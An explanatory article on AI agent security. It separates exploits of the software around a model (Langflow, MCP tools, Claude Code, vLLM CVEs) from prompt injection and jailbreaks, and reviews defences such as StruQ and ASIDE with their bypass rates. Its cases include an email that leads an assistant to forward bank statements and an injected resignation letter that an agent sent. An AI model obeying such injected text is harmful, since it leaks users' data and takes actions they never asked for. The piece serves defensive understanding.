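# Attacking the machine and persuading the model: two ways to compromise an AI agent

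## How an AI agent is built and where an attacker can reach it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that what it writes can run a command, change a file or send an email. The term has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives a working definition that is roughly a system that uses outside tools to pursue a goal for a user. This covers coding agents that edit and run programs on a developer's computer, as well as assistants that browse the web or handle someone's email.

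Agents attract attackers because they already have access to things worth stealing. An attacker can turn an agent against its owner in two ways. One is to exploit a flaw in the ordinary software around the model, an attack that works whatever the model would have decided. The other is to give the model text that leads it to do what the attacker wants.

The model only takes in text and produces text. A program called the harness does everything else. It assembles the model's input, reads its output and uses tools to carry out the actions requested there. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a tool as any outside capability the agent can call, such as a database or an online service. Many agents also have a memory, which is stored text that the harness can retrieve later. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes in detail the harness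 of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex works on programs rather than mail, but an email assistant can run on the same loop.

### One request, from inbox to summary

Suppose a user asks an assistant running on a laptop to summarise eleven unread emails, one of which is from a stranger.

The harness first builds the model's input, called the prompt. The user's request is a small part of it. The system prompt comes before the request and contains the developer's standing instructions about what the assistant is for and which rules it should keep. The prompt also lists the tools, with each one's name, a line on what it does and the arguments it takes. Codex adds a note on which folders it may write to and when it must ask the user first. Every message in the prompt has a role, which determines how much weight the message should have. Bolin explains that OpenAI's interface ranks the roles from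 highest to lowest as system, developer, user and assistant, where "assistant" labels the model's own earlier replies.

An attacker can reach the agent even at this early stage. The harness is an ordinary program that reads configuration files, holds logins and opens network connections, and a bug in its code can let someone in before the model has received any text. The tool descriptions are a less obvious way in. Many of them come from tool servers, separate programs that offer tools to an agent, often over a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so whoever controls such a server writes part of the prompt. The server can also change its list of tools in the middle of a conversation, which Bolin mentions because it slows Codex down.

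The harness now sends the prompt to the model. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with its number in the model's vocabulary. The model uses these numbers to compute a likely next token, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the process until the response is complete. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can handle at a time, counting both input and output. Anything the model is to take into account about the current task has to fit inside it.

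The model receives the system prompt, the user's message and text from tools as one continuous sequence. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how special tags in this sequence mark where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins. Developers also intend the tags to convey authority, so that the system prompt outranks the user and text from a tool is treated as information, not as instructions. No mechanism in the model enforces this ranking. According to David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, a language model has no internal division between data and instructions and predicts the next token from all the text so far.

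A model learns to act on the tags through training. It is first trained on a huge body of text, after which it simply continues whatever text it is given, and it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers then train it on requests paired with good responses, and on human judgements of which response is better, until it does what a request asks. They can also train it to favour the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. OpenAI calls its research on this the Instruction Hierarchy, and its *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) presents the research as work towards models that distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted ones. Such training makes a model tend to favour the higher-ranked instruction, but how strongly it does so has to be measured.

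In the mail example, the model cannot open the mailbox itself, so it writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. This call names the mail tool, and its arguments specify all unread messages. Each pass through the model ends with either a tool call or a final answer for the user, and the harness has to identify which it has received and act on it.

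The code that receives the call should treat it with some suspicion. If a tool pastes the model's arguments straight into a database query or a command line, an unusual argument can make it do something its programmers never intended. Unit 42 notes more generally that tools expose an agent to classic software faults, including remote code execution, which lets an outsider run commands of their choice on someone else's computer. This is one of the most serious faults because an attacker who can run any command can read whatever the compromised account can read and no longer needs the agent.

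The harness carries out the call with the user's permissions, which are the rules for what an account may do on a computer or an online service. Because the login is valid, the mail service hands over the messages, and it would do the same for a request the user never wanted. Much therefore depends on what the login allows. Summarising needs permission to read mail, but the same tool may also have permission to send and delete it. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, in which an attacker who can sway the model has direct access to every tool the model can call.

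A sandbox is one way to narrow this. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines it as a restricted environment that keeps a program away from system resources it is not authorised to use, which usually means most of the disk and the network. A sandbox limits the damage from a bad command regardless of who came up with it, but it does not restrict anything that runs outside it, and users may misjudge where its boundary is. Codex's sandbox covers only Codex's own tool for running commands. Tools from MCP servers fall outside it and have to enforce their own limits, so if an assistant built like Codex reached its mailbox through such a server, the sandbox would not cover anything it did with the mail. Some products add a human check. OpenAI, for example, often designs its agents to ask for confirmation before they send an email or complete a purchase.

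This step also exposes the tool server and the host computer. An attacker who breaks into the server can use the mail it handles and the login, if the server holds it. The attacker can also alter what the server sends back, which is why the Frontier Model Forum counts a compromised tool as both a malicious-code threat and a way to feed instructions to the model. The host computer is the laptop that runs the harness. Malware there can copy stored logins and read the mail without involving the AI.

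The mail tool returns the eleven messages. The harness appends them to the prompt and sends the full prompt to the model again. The model now receives text written by a stranger, who didn't have to break into anything. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls a tool that can access email "a perfect source of untrusted content", because an attacker can simply write to the address.

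An advertisement from a stranger only adds a line to the summary. If a stranger's message contains instructions, the model receives them in the same sequence as the user's request, with only the tags and its training to keep them apart. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, hidden instructions direct the agent to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. In a similar example from OpenAI, a user asks an agent to answer the overnight mail and the agent ends up sharing bank statements. An assistant that could only read mail would do less harm. Its summary might omit a message or repeat a falsehood, but the damage would stop there if the assistant had no other way to send data out. That condition is harder to meet than it looks because, as Willison points out, loading an image from the web or showing the user a link can be enough to leak stolen information.

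The stranger's text also persists. After each tool call, Codex sends the model a new prompt that contains the whole of the old one, so a message that arrived at the second step can still be in the prompt at the fortieth. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. When the conversation grows too long for the context window, Codex replaces it with a condensed version, which may keep some of the stranger's message. The text can last even longer if it enters the agent's memory. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent can keep acting on corrupt information in its memory long after the original source is gone.

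A turn ordinarily ends when the model stops writing tool calls and writes a summary, which the harness shows to the user.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

If the model acts on the stranger's instructions, they are a prompt injection, which is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction. In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which OpenAI's GPT-3 was given a text to translate and instead obeyed an order inside it. Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. In February 2023, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described the indirect form, in which the attacker has no access to the system and plants the text where the system will pick it up. The paper demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other targets.

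Injection is direct when the attacker enters the text into the application themselves. Three days after Willison's post, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer anyone who mentioned remote work, and people quickly found that by writing to it they could make it say things no employer would want to publish. In indirect injection, the agent picks up the text from material it reads for someone else. The text may be on a web page that a search turns up, in a public code repository, or in a snippet that a user copies and pastes without looking closely. Greshake and colleagues class email as an active route because the attacker sends the text to the target instead of waiting for a search to find it.

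Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old attack on websites. A careless site builds its database commands by pasting a visitor's input into a template, so a visitor can include a command in the input and the database will run it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the template and the input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. In 2022 Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture. David C thinks the comparison is now dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect such a fix. He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with few privileges tricks into acting for them. The email assistant fits that description rather well.

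A jailbreak, by contrast, is input from a user that gets a model to break its developer's safety rules, for example by producing a recipe for a weapon. Users reported jailbreaks of ChatGPT shortly after its release, and many relied on a made-up scenario in which the rules did not apply. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in the email example. The stranger in that example may also ask for nothing that a safety rule forbids, since mail assistants routinely forward messages, so a model that refused every request for a weapon recipe could still forward the bank statements.

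Sources disagree on whether jailbreaking counts as prompt injection. Willison (2024) objected that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. Under the definitions in that post, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if someone has joined trusted text to untrusted text. The security company Pillar Security points out that two widely used threat catalogues, OWASP's list for language-model applications and MITRE ATLAS, file jailbreaking under prompt injection. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection only when the user's message impersonates a role with more authority, such as the system prompt.

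The dispute over terms matters in practice. Willison argues that developers who think injection and jailbreaking are the same thing tend to dismiss both as an embarrassment for the company that made the model, and then connect that model to their own users' email.

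## What separates an attack on the machine from persuading the model

A bug in an assistant's mail tool and a well-worded message from a stranger can both give an attacker a user's bank statements. An investigator can tell the two attacks apart by replacing the model with one that does the user's task but never acts on the attacker's text, while leaving the software, the permissions and the attacker's material unchanged. If the attack still works, it was an attack on the machine, and if it fails, it depended on the original model's choice.

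This claim is about the probability, p(M), that the attacker reaches the goal when the agent runs on model M and nothing else changes. In an attack on the machine, p(M) stays the same when the model is replaced. When the attacker has to persuade the model, p(M) varies from one model to another and drops to zero for the replacement. Even if p(M) drops to zero, the software may still be at fault, since some attacks need both a willing model and a software weakness.

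The replacement model has to keep doing the user's work. Suppose a malformed attachment triggers a bug in the mail program. A replacement that did nothing would never open the inbox, so the attack would fail and the tester would wrongly blame the original model for a fault in the mail program.

"Acting on" the attacker's text also has to include using false data from it, as well as obeying instructions in it. A fake invoice with the attacker's account number may contain no instruction, but a model that copies the number into a payment has still done what the attacker wanted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that false data can corrupt the arguments of a tool call even when the agent follows no outside instruction. So the replacement may read and summarise the text, but the text must not change anything else the replacement does.

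NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* describes a clear example of an attack on the machine. Developers distribute models as files, and some file formats can hold program code alongside the model's weights. Some frameworks run that code when they load the file, which can give an attacker remote code execution. The code runs before the model produces any tokens, so the attack works no matter how well the model resists manipulation. NVIDIA concludes that the model "isn't implicated" and that a safe file format or a different framework removes the risk.

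*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a good example of persuasion. Atlas is a browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI trained a language model to search for prompt injections against the agent, and one of the attacks it found was an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation letter instead. The attack exploited no bug in the browser or the mail service. A model that didn't follow the email's instructions would have written the out-of-office reply. OpenAI's fix was close to a swap test on the live product, because it gave all Atlas users a new version of the model trained against such attacks, but OpenAI also strengthened the safeguards around the model.

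### The case against the SQL comparison

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database. Imagine a library website that lets visitors search by author and pastes whatever they type between two quotation marks:

`SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = '...'`

A search for "Tolkien" succeeds but a search for "O'Brien" fails, because the database treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark, parses "Brien" as part of the command and reports an error. The visitor has accidentally turned data into part of the command. An attacker would do this deliberately, following the apostrophe with text that the database could run.

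The fix is to send the command and the input separately, in what programmers call a parameterised query. The command has a placeholder where the name should go, and the database interprets the command before it receives "O'Brien". It then compares the whole name, including the apostrophe, with the author column. Some developers try to remove dangerous characters from the input instead, but CISA and the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024) calls this approach brittle and easy to bypass.

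Mixing commands with data is a mistake older than SQL. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) traces it to payphones. The telephone network used a 2600 Hz tone on the voice line to signal that a caller had hung up. A toy whistle from a cereal box happened to produce the same tone, so people could use it to make free calls. The phone system eventually moved its signals to a separate channel, which callers could not reach by making sounds on the voice line.

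Prompt injection looks like one more case of the same mistake. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre argues that it differs in a way that matters:

1. A database handles commands and data differently. It carries out a command, and it stores data or uses it in a query.
2. The fixes that work, such as parameterised queries, enforce this difference.
3. A language model has no such difference to enforce, because it only predicts the next token.
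4. Detecting injections, marking text as data and training models to prefer instructions all try to lay the distinction over a technology that lacks it.

David C therefore sees "a good chance" that developers will never be able to fix prompt injection as completely as they can fix SQL injection. The practical advice is to make attacks less likely and less damaging, and to keep language models out of systems where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

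The Centre's preferred comparison, the confused deputy, comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes the company's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. The compiler had permission to write usage statistics in its own directory, and users could give it the name of a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

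Hardy found nothing wrong with the code that wrote the output, which had been correct until someone gave the compiler the extra permission. The problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not specify which one it was using. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants access to it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user with no capability for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it.

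David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because he thinks designers can fix a classical confused deputy but not a model. The reason may be that Hardy's remedy let the compiler's programmers decide in advance which authority to use for each purpose, whereas a model that has to choose between two authorities does so after reading text that may come partly from the attacker.

But the remedy also worked without making the compiler any better at judging its input, and part of it carries over to agents. David C recommends a rule that came out of a discussion on X: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. An assistant that had just read a stranger's email could then do no more than the stranger could. According to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*, however, the rule's author acknowledged that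 it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

### Old flaws outlive their fixes

Some records suggest that SQL injection is still a problem, although David C writes that it is now rare in websites after a decade of breaches. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* ranks it second, up from third the year before. GCVE's vulnerability database lists 28,615 records under it, some of them from 2026. CISA and the FBI issued their alert after attackers used SQL injection in a file-transfer product to compromise its users, affecting thousands of organisations. The database system MySQL had offered the fix since 2004.

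These sources track flawed products, not the share of websites with a flaw, so the Centre may still be right about websites. But they do weaken the contrast between a solved problem and an unsolvable one. A narrower difference remains, because a developer who parameterises a query is certain to remove the flaw from that query, and nobody can yet guarantee the same for a prompt.

Buffer overflows fit the Centre's argument less well than databases do. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data into an area of memory than it can hold, and the excess can change what the computer runs next. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) recounts about three decades of defences. Processors gained the ability to block execution of memory set aside for data, so attackers reused code that was already in the program. No single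 boundary solved the problem, but the layers of defence together made attacks much harder. Buffer overflows are therefore a more hopeful precedent for prompt injection than SQL injection is, though progress was slow.

### Can a model keep instructions and data apart?

A model outputs only token predictions, but this doesn't determine what it computes to produce them. Pant and colleagues fed system prompts and ordinary user messages to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and measured the distance between its internal representations of the two. The distance rose from 0.61 at the input to 0.91 a quarter of the way through the model, then fell to 0.76 near the output. System prompts also differ from user messages in subject and style, so some of that distance may not reflect who wrote the text. Still, the model seems to partly distinguish the two, though nothing forces it to act on that distinction.

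The same paper tries to turn the Centre's intuition into a theorem. Suppose an observer sees only the model's representation of some text and has to guess whether the text came from a trusted source. If both sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 if the two never overlap. A distance of 0.98 leaves an error of 1%. At the input there is always some overlap, because a word like "the" has the same representation whoever wrote it. For the deeper layers, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap. They add that training can cover only finitely many ways of encoding a request, while attackers have endlessly many to choose from. They conclude that no defence inside a model that processes both kinds of text together can guarantee perfect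 prevention.

This is correct as a statement about guarantees, but it is weaker than it sounds. For anything that learns from examples, good behaviour on the training examples doesn't prove good behaviour elsewhere, but it doesn't prove bad behaviour either. The paper's security condition also doesn't fit prompt injection well. It requires only that decisions such as tool calls stay the same when someone re-encodes untrusted text without changing its meaning, so a model that followed every instruction in every email, however encoded, would satisfy it.

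The theorem does not apply to designs that enforce a boundary, and researchers have tried to build them. StruQ, by Chen and colleagues, changes the input format. The application supplies the prompt and the data separately, and an ordinary program joins them with special markers. The program also strips anything resembling those markers from the data, so that an attacker can't forge the boundary. The researchers then fine-tuned models to ignore stray instructions in the data, using examples that contained them.

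Hand-written attacks succeeded in less than 2% of test cases on the Llama and Mistral models. Software-optimised attacks succeeded more often. On Llama, StruQ cut the success rate of one such method from 97% to 9%, but that of another only from 97% to 58%. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) weakened StruQ further with adaptive attacks, which are revised to suit the defence, and noted that the original success rates were based mainly on a single injected instruction.

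StruQ works much like a parameterised query until the text enters the model. After that, it has no equivalent of the database's parser. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the lack of a grammar in prompts, whereas SQL has one that lets a parser separate code from data. A StruQ model has only learned to ignore instructions in the data, and this can fail on an unfamiliar input.

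*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) moves the boundary between instructions and data into the model. A model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees, so the word "send" has one representation in the user's request and a different one in an email. The surrounding software decides which text counts as data, and an attacker's text cannot change that decision.

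With ASIDE, a simple classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens with 100% accuracy as soon as they entered the model, but attacks still got through. Averaged over six models, ASIDE cut the success rate on one set of indirect injections from 14.7% to 4.9%, and on a harder set only from 45% to 36%. Giving the injected text the embeddings of an instruction made the model carry out the injection almost twice as often, so the label affects behaviour but doesn't determine it. Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE as the kind of separation their theorem calls for, but a model can still follow instructions in the email when every word of it is correctly labelled as data.

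Zverev and colleagues tested models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, small by current standards, in single exchanges and without safety training. Combining the design with such training could well give better results. An agent that takes hundreds of steps is a harder case, because it has to use what it reads to decide what to do next.

### What a 99.9% defence is worth

Suppose an assistant resists 99.9% of injection attempts. An attacker who makes a thousand independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63). An attacker who sends one message to each of a million such assistants can expect about a thousand successes.

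Real attempts are rarely independent, and this usually favours the attacker. OpenAI's automated attacker tries each injection in a simulator, reads how the agent would respond and revises the text several times before using it. Outsiders can't see the agent's reasoning as this attacker can, but they can test injections on their own accounts. A score of 99.9% on a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence that an agent will resist a message refined this way. Repeated attempts don't help against a parameterised query, because it always treats the input as data.

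Defenses against prompt injection can be good enough without being perfect. If one attempt in a million succeeded, a thousand independent attempts would give the attacker only about a 0.1% chance. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether a successful attack puts a false line in a summary or empties a bank account. OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams, and expects neither to be eliminated. Companies accept that their staff can be defrauded, and reduce the risk by limiting what any one clerk can approve.

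### How the two differ in practice

Many software flaws reproduce every time, given the same version and the same input. Others don't, since operating systems often randomise where a program sits in memory, which can make an otherwise reliable exploit work only some of the time. Persuasion normally works only some of the time, because models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same email may work in one run and fail in the next. When OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty programme for safety problems, it required attacks that hijack a user's agent to work at least 50% of the time. An injection that works one time in three would not qualify, though an attacker who could try it three times would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once.

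A software patch can remove a flaw from every copy that installs it, whereas retraining a model makes attacks succeed less often. CVE, the public system for recording vulnerabilities, is better suited to flaws that can be patched. NVIDIA argues that CVE records exist to track discrete, fixable weaknesses and so should apply to applications and frameworks, with a possible exception for models deliberately poisoned in training. OpenAI (2025) likewise assigns CVE numbers to flaws in software it distributes and excludes model behaviour such as jailbreaks.

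A flaw can have a CVE record even when exploiting it depends on the model's choice. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists a CVE record for a prompt injection flaw in GitLab, a platform for hosting code, and the record includes the affected versions. This is possible because GitLab's developers can change how their product builds a prompt or what it does with the model's answer, and they release such changes in numbered versions.

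Different people also have to fix the two problems. Whoever maintains a faulty program can patch it, and its users can install the patch. Making a model harder to persuade usually takes someone who can train it. OpenAI controls both the model and the browser in Atlas, but a small company that builds a mail assistant on another firm's model has to wait for the model's next version. In the meantime, it can cut the assistant's permissions.

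An attack on the machine may leave a crash, an unfamiliar process or an unexplained network connection in the system's ordinary logs. After a successful persuasion, those logs can look normal, showing a valid login and a well-formed call to a permitted tool. The call looks wrong only when compared with what the user asked for. David C therefore suggests recording the model's full input and output along with its tool calls, and watching for failed calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries to get an injection right. Investigators can then read the attacker's text and actually run the swap test by giving the same input to another model. They would need to repeat the test many times, because a single run proves very little.

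## Compromises in which the model is never consulted

Agents run on ordinary servers and laptops, which attackers can break into without interacting with the model. The best-documented cases involve Langflow, an open-source tool for building agents from ready-made parts with little programming. SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026) reports that Langflow has more than 145,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, where users star projects they like.

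### Langflow

A flaw in Langflow, made public in April 2025, let anyone who could reach a server over the network run code on it without logging in. NIST's official US record, *CVE-2025-3248 Detail*, lists every version before 1.3.0 as affected and classes the flaw partly as a missing login check on a critical function. On 5 May the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used, and set a deadline of 26 May to fix it or stop using the product.

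The Langflow flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual severity scale, according to *Critical Langflow Vulnerability (CVE-2025-3248) Actively Exploited to Deliver Flodrix Botnet* by the security company Trend Micro. Trend Micro had found attackers using the flaw to install Flodrix, malware that adds a server to a network of hijacked machines. The attackers gained full control of the server and could use it to flood other sites with traffic, and possibly to steal data. SecurityWeek's *Recent Langflow Vulnerability Exploited by Flodrix Botnet* notes that a patch was already out when the flaw came to light, so many victims had probably not updated.

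The attack would have worked whichever model a server's agents used, and presumably also on a server where nobody had built an agent yet.

Langflow's developers fixed that flaw, but others followed. A second one, made public on 17 March 2026, also let outsiders run code without logging in. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-379* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, rates it 9.8 as well. SC Media reports that the first attempt to exploit it reached decoy servers run by the security company Sysdig within 20 hours. An attacker had taken sensitive data from one of them shortly before hour 25, so an administrator who waited little more than a day to update could have been too late.

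CISA listed another exploited Langflow flaw in July, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Four Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in Adobe ColdFusion, Joomla, and Langflow* (2026). It listed one more in August, which ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities to KEV* (2026) describes as critical. The August flaw again scored 9.8 and gave outsiders full control of default installations. *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* (2026), a government alert from CSA Singapore, lists versions 1.0.0 through 1.10.0 as affected and tells users to update.

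That range includes 1.3.0, the version that fixed the 2025 flaw. Someone who updated promptly in 2025 could therefore have kept running a server with another, equally serious flaw for more than a year.

### Tool servers and connectors

Anthropic launched the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. *Prompt Injection Attacks in Large Language Models and AI Agent Systems* (2025) explains that MCP servers are often small programs on the user's own computer. A mistake in the connecting software can therefore expose the whole computer.

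In July 2025 researchers disclosed a flaw in mcp-remote, a program that lets an agent on a laptop use tool servers elsewhere on the internet. The flaw, CVE-2025-6514, scored 9.6 out of 10 for severity. A malicious server could run commands on the computer that connected to it, because mcp-remote used an address the server supplied during login without checking it. This happened while the two programs were still setting up the connection, before the model had received even a tool description from the server. Version 0.1.16 fixed the flaw.

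A month earlier Anthropic had fixed a flaw in MCP Inspector, its own program for testing tool servers. The flaw, CVE-2025-49596, had a severity score of 9.4. One half of the program accepted commands from the other half without checking who had sent them, so a web page the developer visited could run commands on the developer's machine. Version 0.14.1 fixed this by requiring a secret token. The attack worked even when no agent was running, although the people at risk were those who build tools for agents.

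Other tool flaws involve the model but give it nothing to judge. Unit 42 built two versions of an investment assistant, one on the agent framework CrewAI and one on AutoGen, and ran the same nine attacks on both. Most of the weaknesses came from insecure design, bad configuration and unsafe tools, not from the framework. In one attack, a user changed a reference to a record and obtained another customer's data because the tool did not check who owned the record.

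The model did make that tool call, but a request for one transaction looks much like a request for another, and a model without information about which customer owns which record can't detect the problem. For the other eight attacks, Unit 42 recommends firmer instructions to the model and filters on the text it receives, sometimes alongside other measures. For this one, it recommends only scanning the tool for vulnerabilities. That seems right, since the model could only infer the ownership information that the database already stores.

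### Coding agents that ran a project too early

Programmers often download other people's projects. These may include settings for the programmer's tools, and some settings can run commands automatically. Coding agents therefore usually ask whether the user trusts a folder before applying its settings, but asking protects the user only if the agent waits for the answer.

A bug in the trust prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let a project run its own code before the user had agreed to anything. The bug affected versions before 1.0.111 and was published in October 2025 as CVE-2025-59536, with a severity score of 8.7. A related flaw, CVE-2026-21852, published in January 2026, let a malicious project make Claude Code send out data, including the user's API key, before the user had confirmed that the project was trustworthy. An API key is the secret code that identifies a customer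 to an online service, so a thief can use it to run up charges on the customer's account. This second flaw scored only 5.3, and version 2.0.65 fixed it.

An attacker still had to trick the programmer into opening the project. The harness then acted before either the model or the programmer could object, so a cautious user who would have looked at the folder and answered "no" was as exposed as a careless one.

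### Saved objects and model servers

Programs often save their working data to a file or send it to another machine, then rebuild it later. Rebuilding is risky if the program lets the data determine what it creates or runs. The model files that run code when a framework loads them are one example, and the same mistake occurs elsewhere in AI software.

LangChain is a widely used framework for building applications on language models. In December 2025 its developers fixed CVE-2025-68664, a vulnerability rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity. LangChain had failed to distinguish its own saved objects from user data made to resemble them, so it could treat an attacker's data as a trusted part of the program. The attacker could then obtain secrets such as API keys from the application's environment. Versions 1.2.5 and 0.3.81 separated the two kinds of data and limited which objects LangChain could create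 when loading saved data.

This is a less pure case than Langflow because some of the data that LangChain saves comes from the model's replies, and an attacker might use prompt injection to get a harmful reply into it. An application that saved a user's form entries directly would have been open to the same attack with no model involved. The same record can therefore cover an attack on the machine in one product and a mixed attack in another, depending on the details of the product.

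Model servers, the programs that run a model and answer requests from many users, have had the same trouble. In April 2025 the developers of vLLM, a popular model server, published CVE-2025-32444, a vulnerability with the maximum severity score of 10. An optional component for spreading work over several machines accepted saved objects from the network and rebuilt them in a way that could run code. Anyone who could reach the component could take over the server. Version 0.8.5 fixed the flaw, which did not affect installations that did not use the component.

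An attacker who controls a model server can read incoming prompts and alter outgoing answers. Even if the model refuses a harmful request, the attacker could intercept the refusal and send the harness a tool call the model never wrote.

CISA confirmed that attackers had used the Langflow flaws. Security researchers reported the flaws in the MCP programs, Claude Code, LangChain and vLLM, and the notices described what an attacker could do but named no victims. A severity score rates the possible harm and the ease of the attack, so a vLLM flaw rated 10 may have caused less damage than a Langflow flaw rated 9.8.

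### The intrusion at Anthropic

An AI company also runs a lot of software unrelated to AI. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that they got in through third-party software. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) specifies sales, HR and IT software and adds that the agents did not go through Claude, Anthropic's model. Cathedral was working under a programme in which Anthropic invites outsiders to look for vulnerabilities.

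According to Cathedral's draft report, which the Washington Post reviewed, the agents reached material including meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Cathedral presented this as a warning to every American company that ordinary business software can undermine even a very advanced organisation. It said it had kept its access to data to the minimum.

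Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but described it as limited, according to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026). The company said the researchers had reached business contacts and some basic user account records, but not users' conversations, source code or model weights. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done.

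Cathedral's figure of 12 hours covers only the time the agents took to find a way in. The whole effort apparently lasted longer, as Anthropic said the researchers had first spent several days trying and failing to break into its own software. The change of target suggests that Anthropic's own software was harder to break into than the software it bought.

According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Post's reporting, Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day. It disabled the affected software until the vendor had confirmed a fix, and said it had found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, read the report at the Post's request. He thought the researchers had found significant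 problems, and that Anthropic could have managed outside software better, though this is hard for everyone.

Both companies have an interest in how the breach is described. Cathedral sells AI security tools, and Yildirim notes that one of its founders was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic has a strong incentive to make the breach look small. Stamos is the closest to an independent witness, but the report he read was written by one side.

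Cathedral has not named the vendors or the flaws, so outsiders can't run the swap test on this case. One of the products might have had an AI feature that the agents manipulated, though neither company has suggested this. According to both accounts, the agents got in through third-party business software. If that is right, the salaries would have been just as exposed even if Claude had exactly the values its developers intended. The intrusion is much weaker evidence about model weights, which the agents did not reach.

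### What a model's values can't affect

A model's values cannot stop an action that nobody asks the model about. To use made-up numbers, suppose that in a given year an agent has a 5% chance of compromise through its software and, independently, a 5% chance through persuasion. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75%. A model that nobody could persuade would reduce this to 5%, and no further improvement to the model would reduce it more. This calculation probably overstates the benefit of a better model, because attackers choose their targets. Cathedral's researchers went to third-party software when the direct route failed, and an attacker who finds a model hard to persuade can likewise look for an unpatched server.

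The model may still notice the intrusion afterwards. An agent working for hours on a compromised machine might come across an unfamiliar program or an unexplained change to a file, and a well-intentioned model would presumably tell the user. That warning could help a lot. Anthropic cut off Cathedral's access on the day of the intrusion because something had flagged it, although neither Chowdhary nor 凤凰网 reports whether a language model helped flag it.

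But the model can notice a break-in only after it has happened, and sometimes only after the theft. In the Claude Code cases, the project could act before the user had answered the trust prompt. The model also gets all its information about the machine through the harness. It has a fair chance of spotting a contradiction if an attacker controls only one tool server, because the attacker can't hide what the other tools report. But an attacker who controls the harness can remove the evidence from the prompt or stop calling the model. The objection is therefore strongest for partial or clumsy intrusions and weakest for the complete control that the Langflow flaws gave.

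The general point still holds when an owner sets a model to watch for intrusions. The owner has then given the model a decision about whether to report them honestly, and that decision depends heavily on the model's values.

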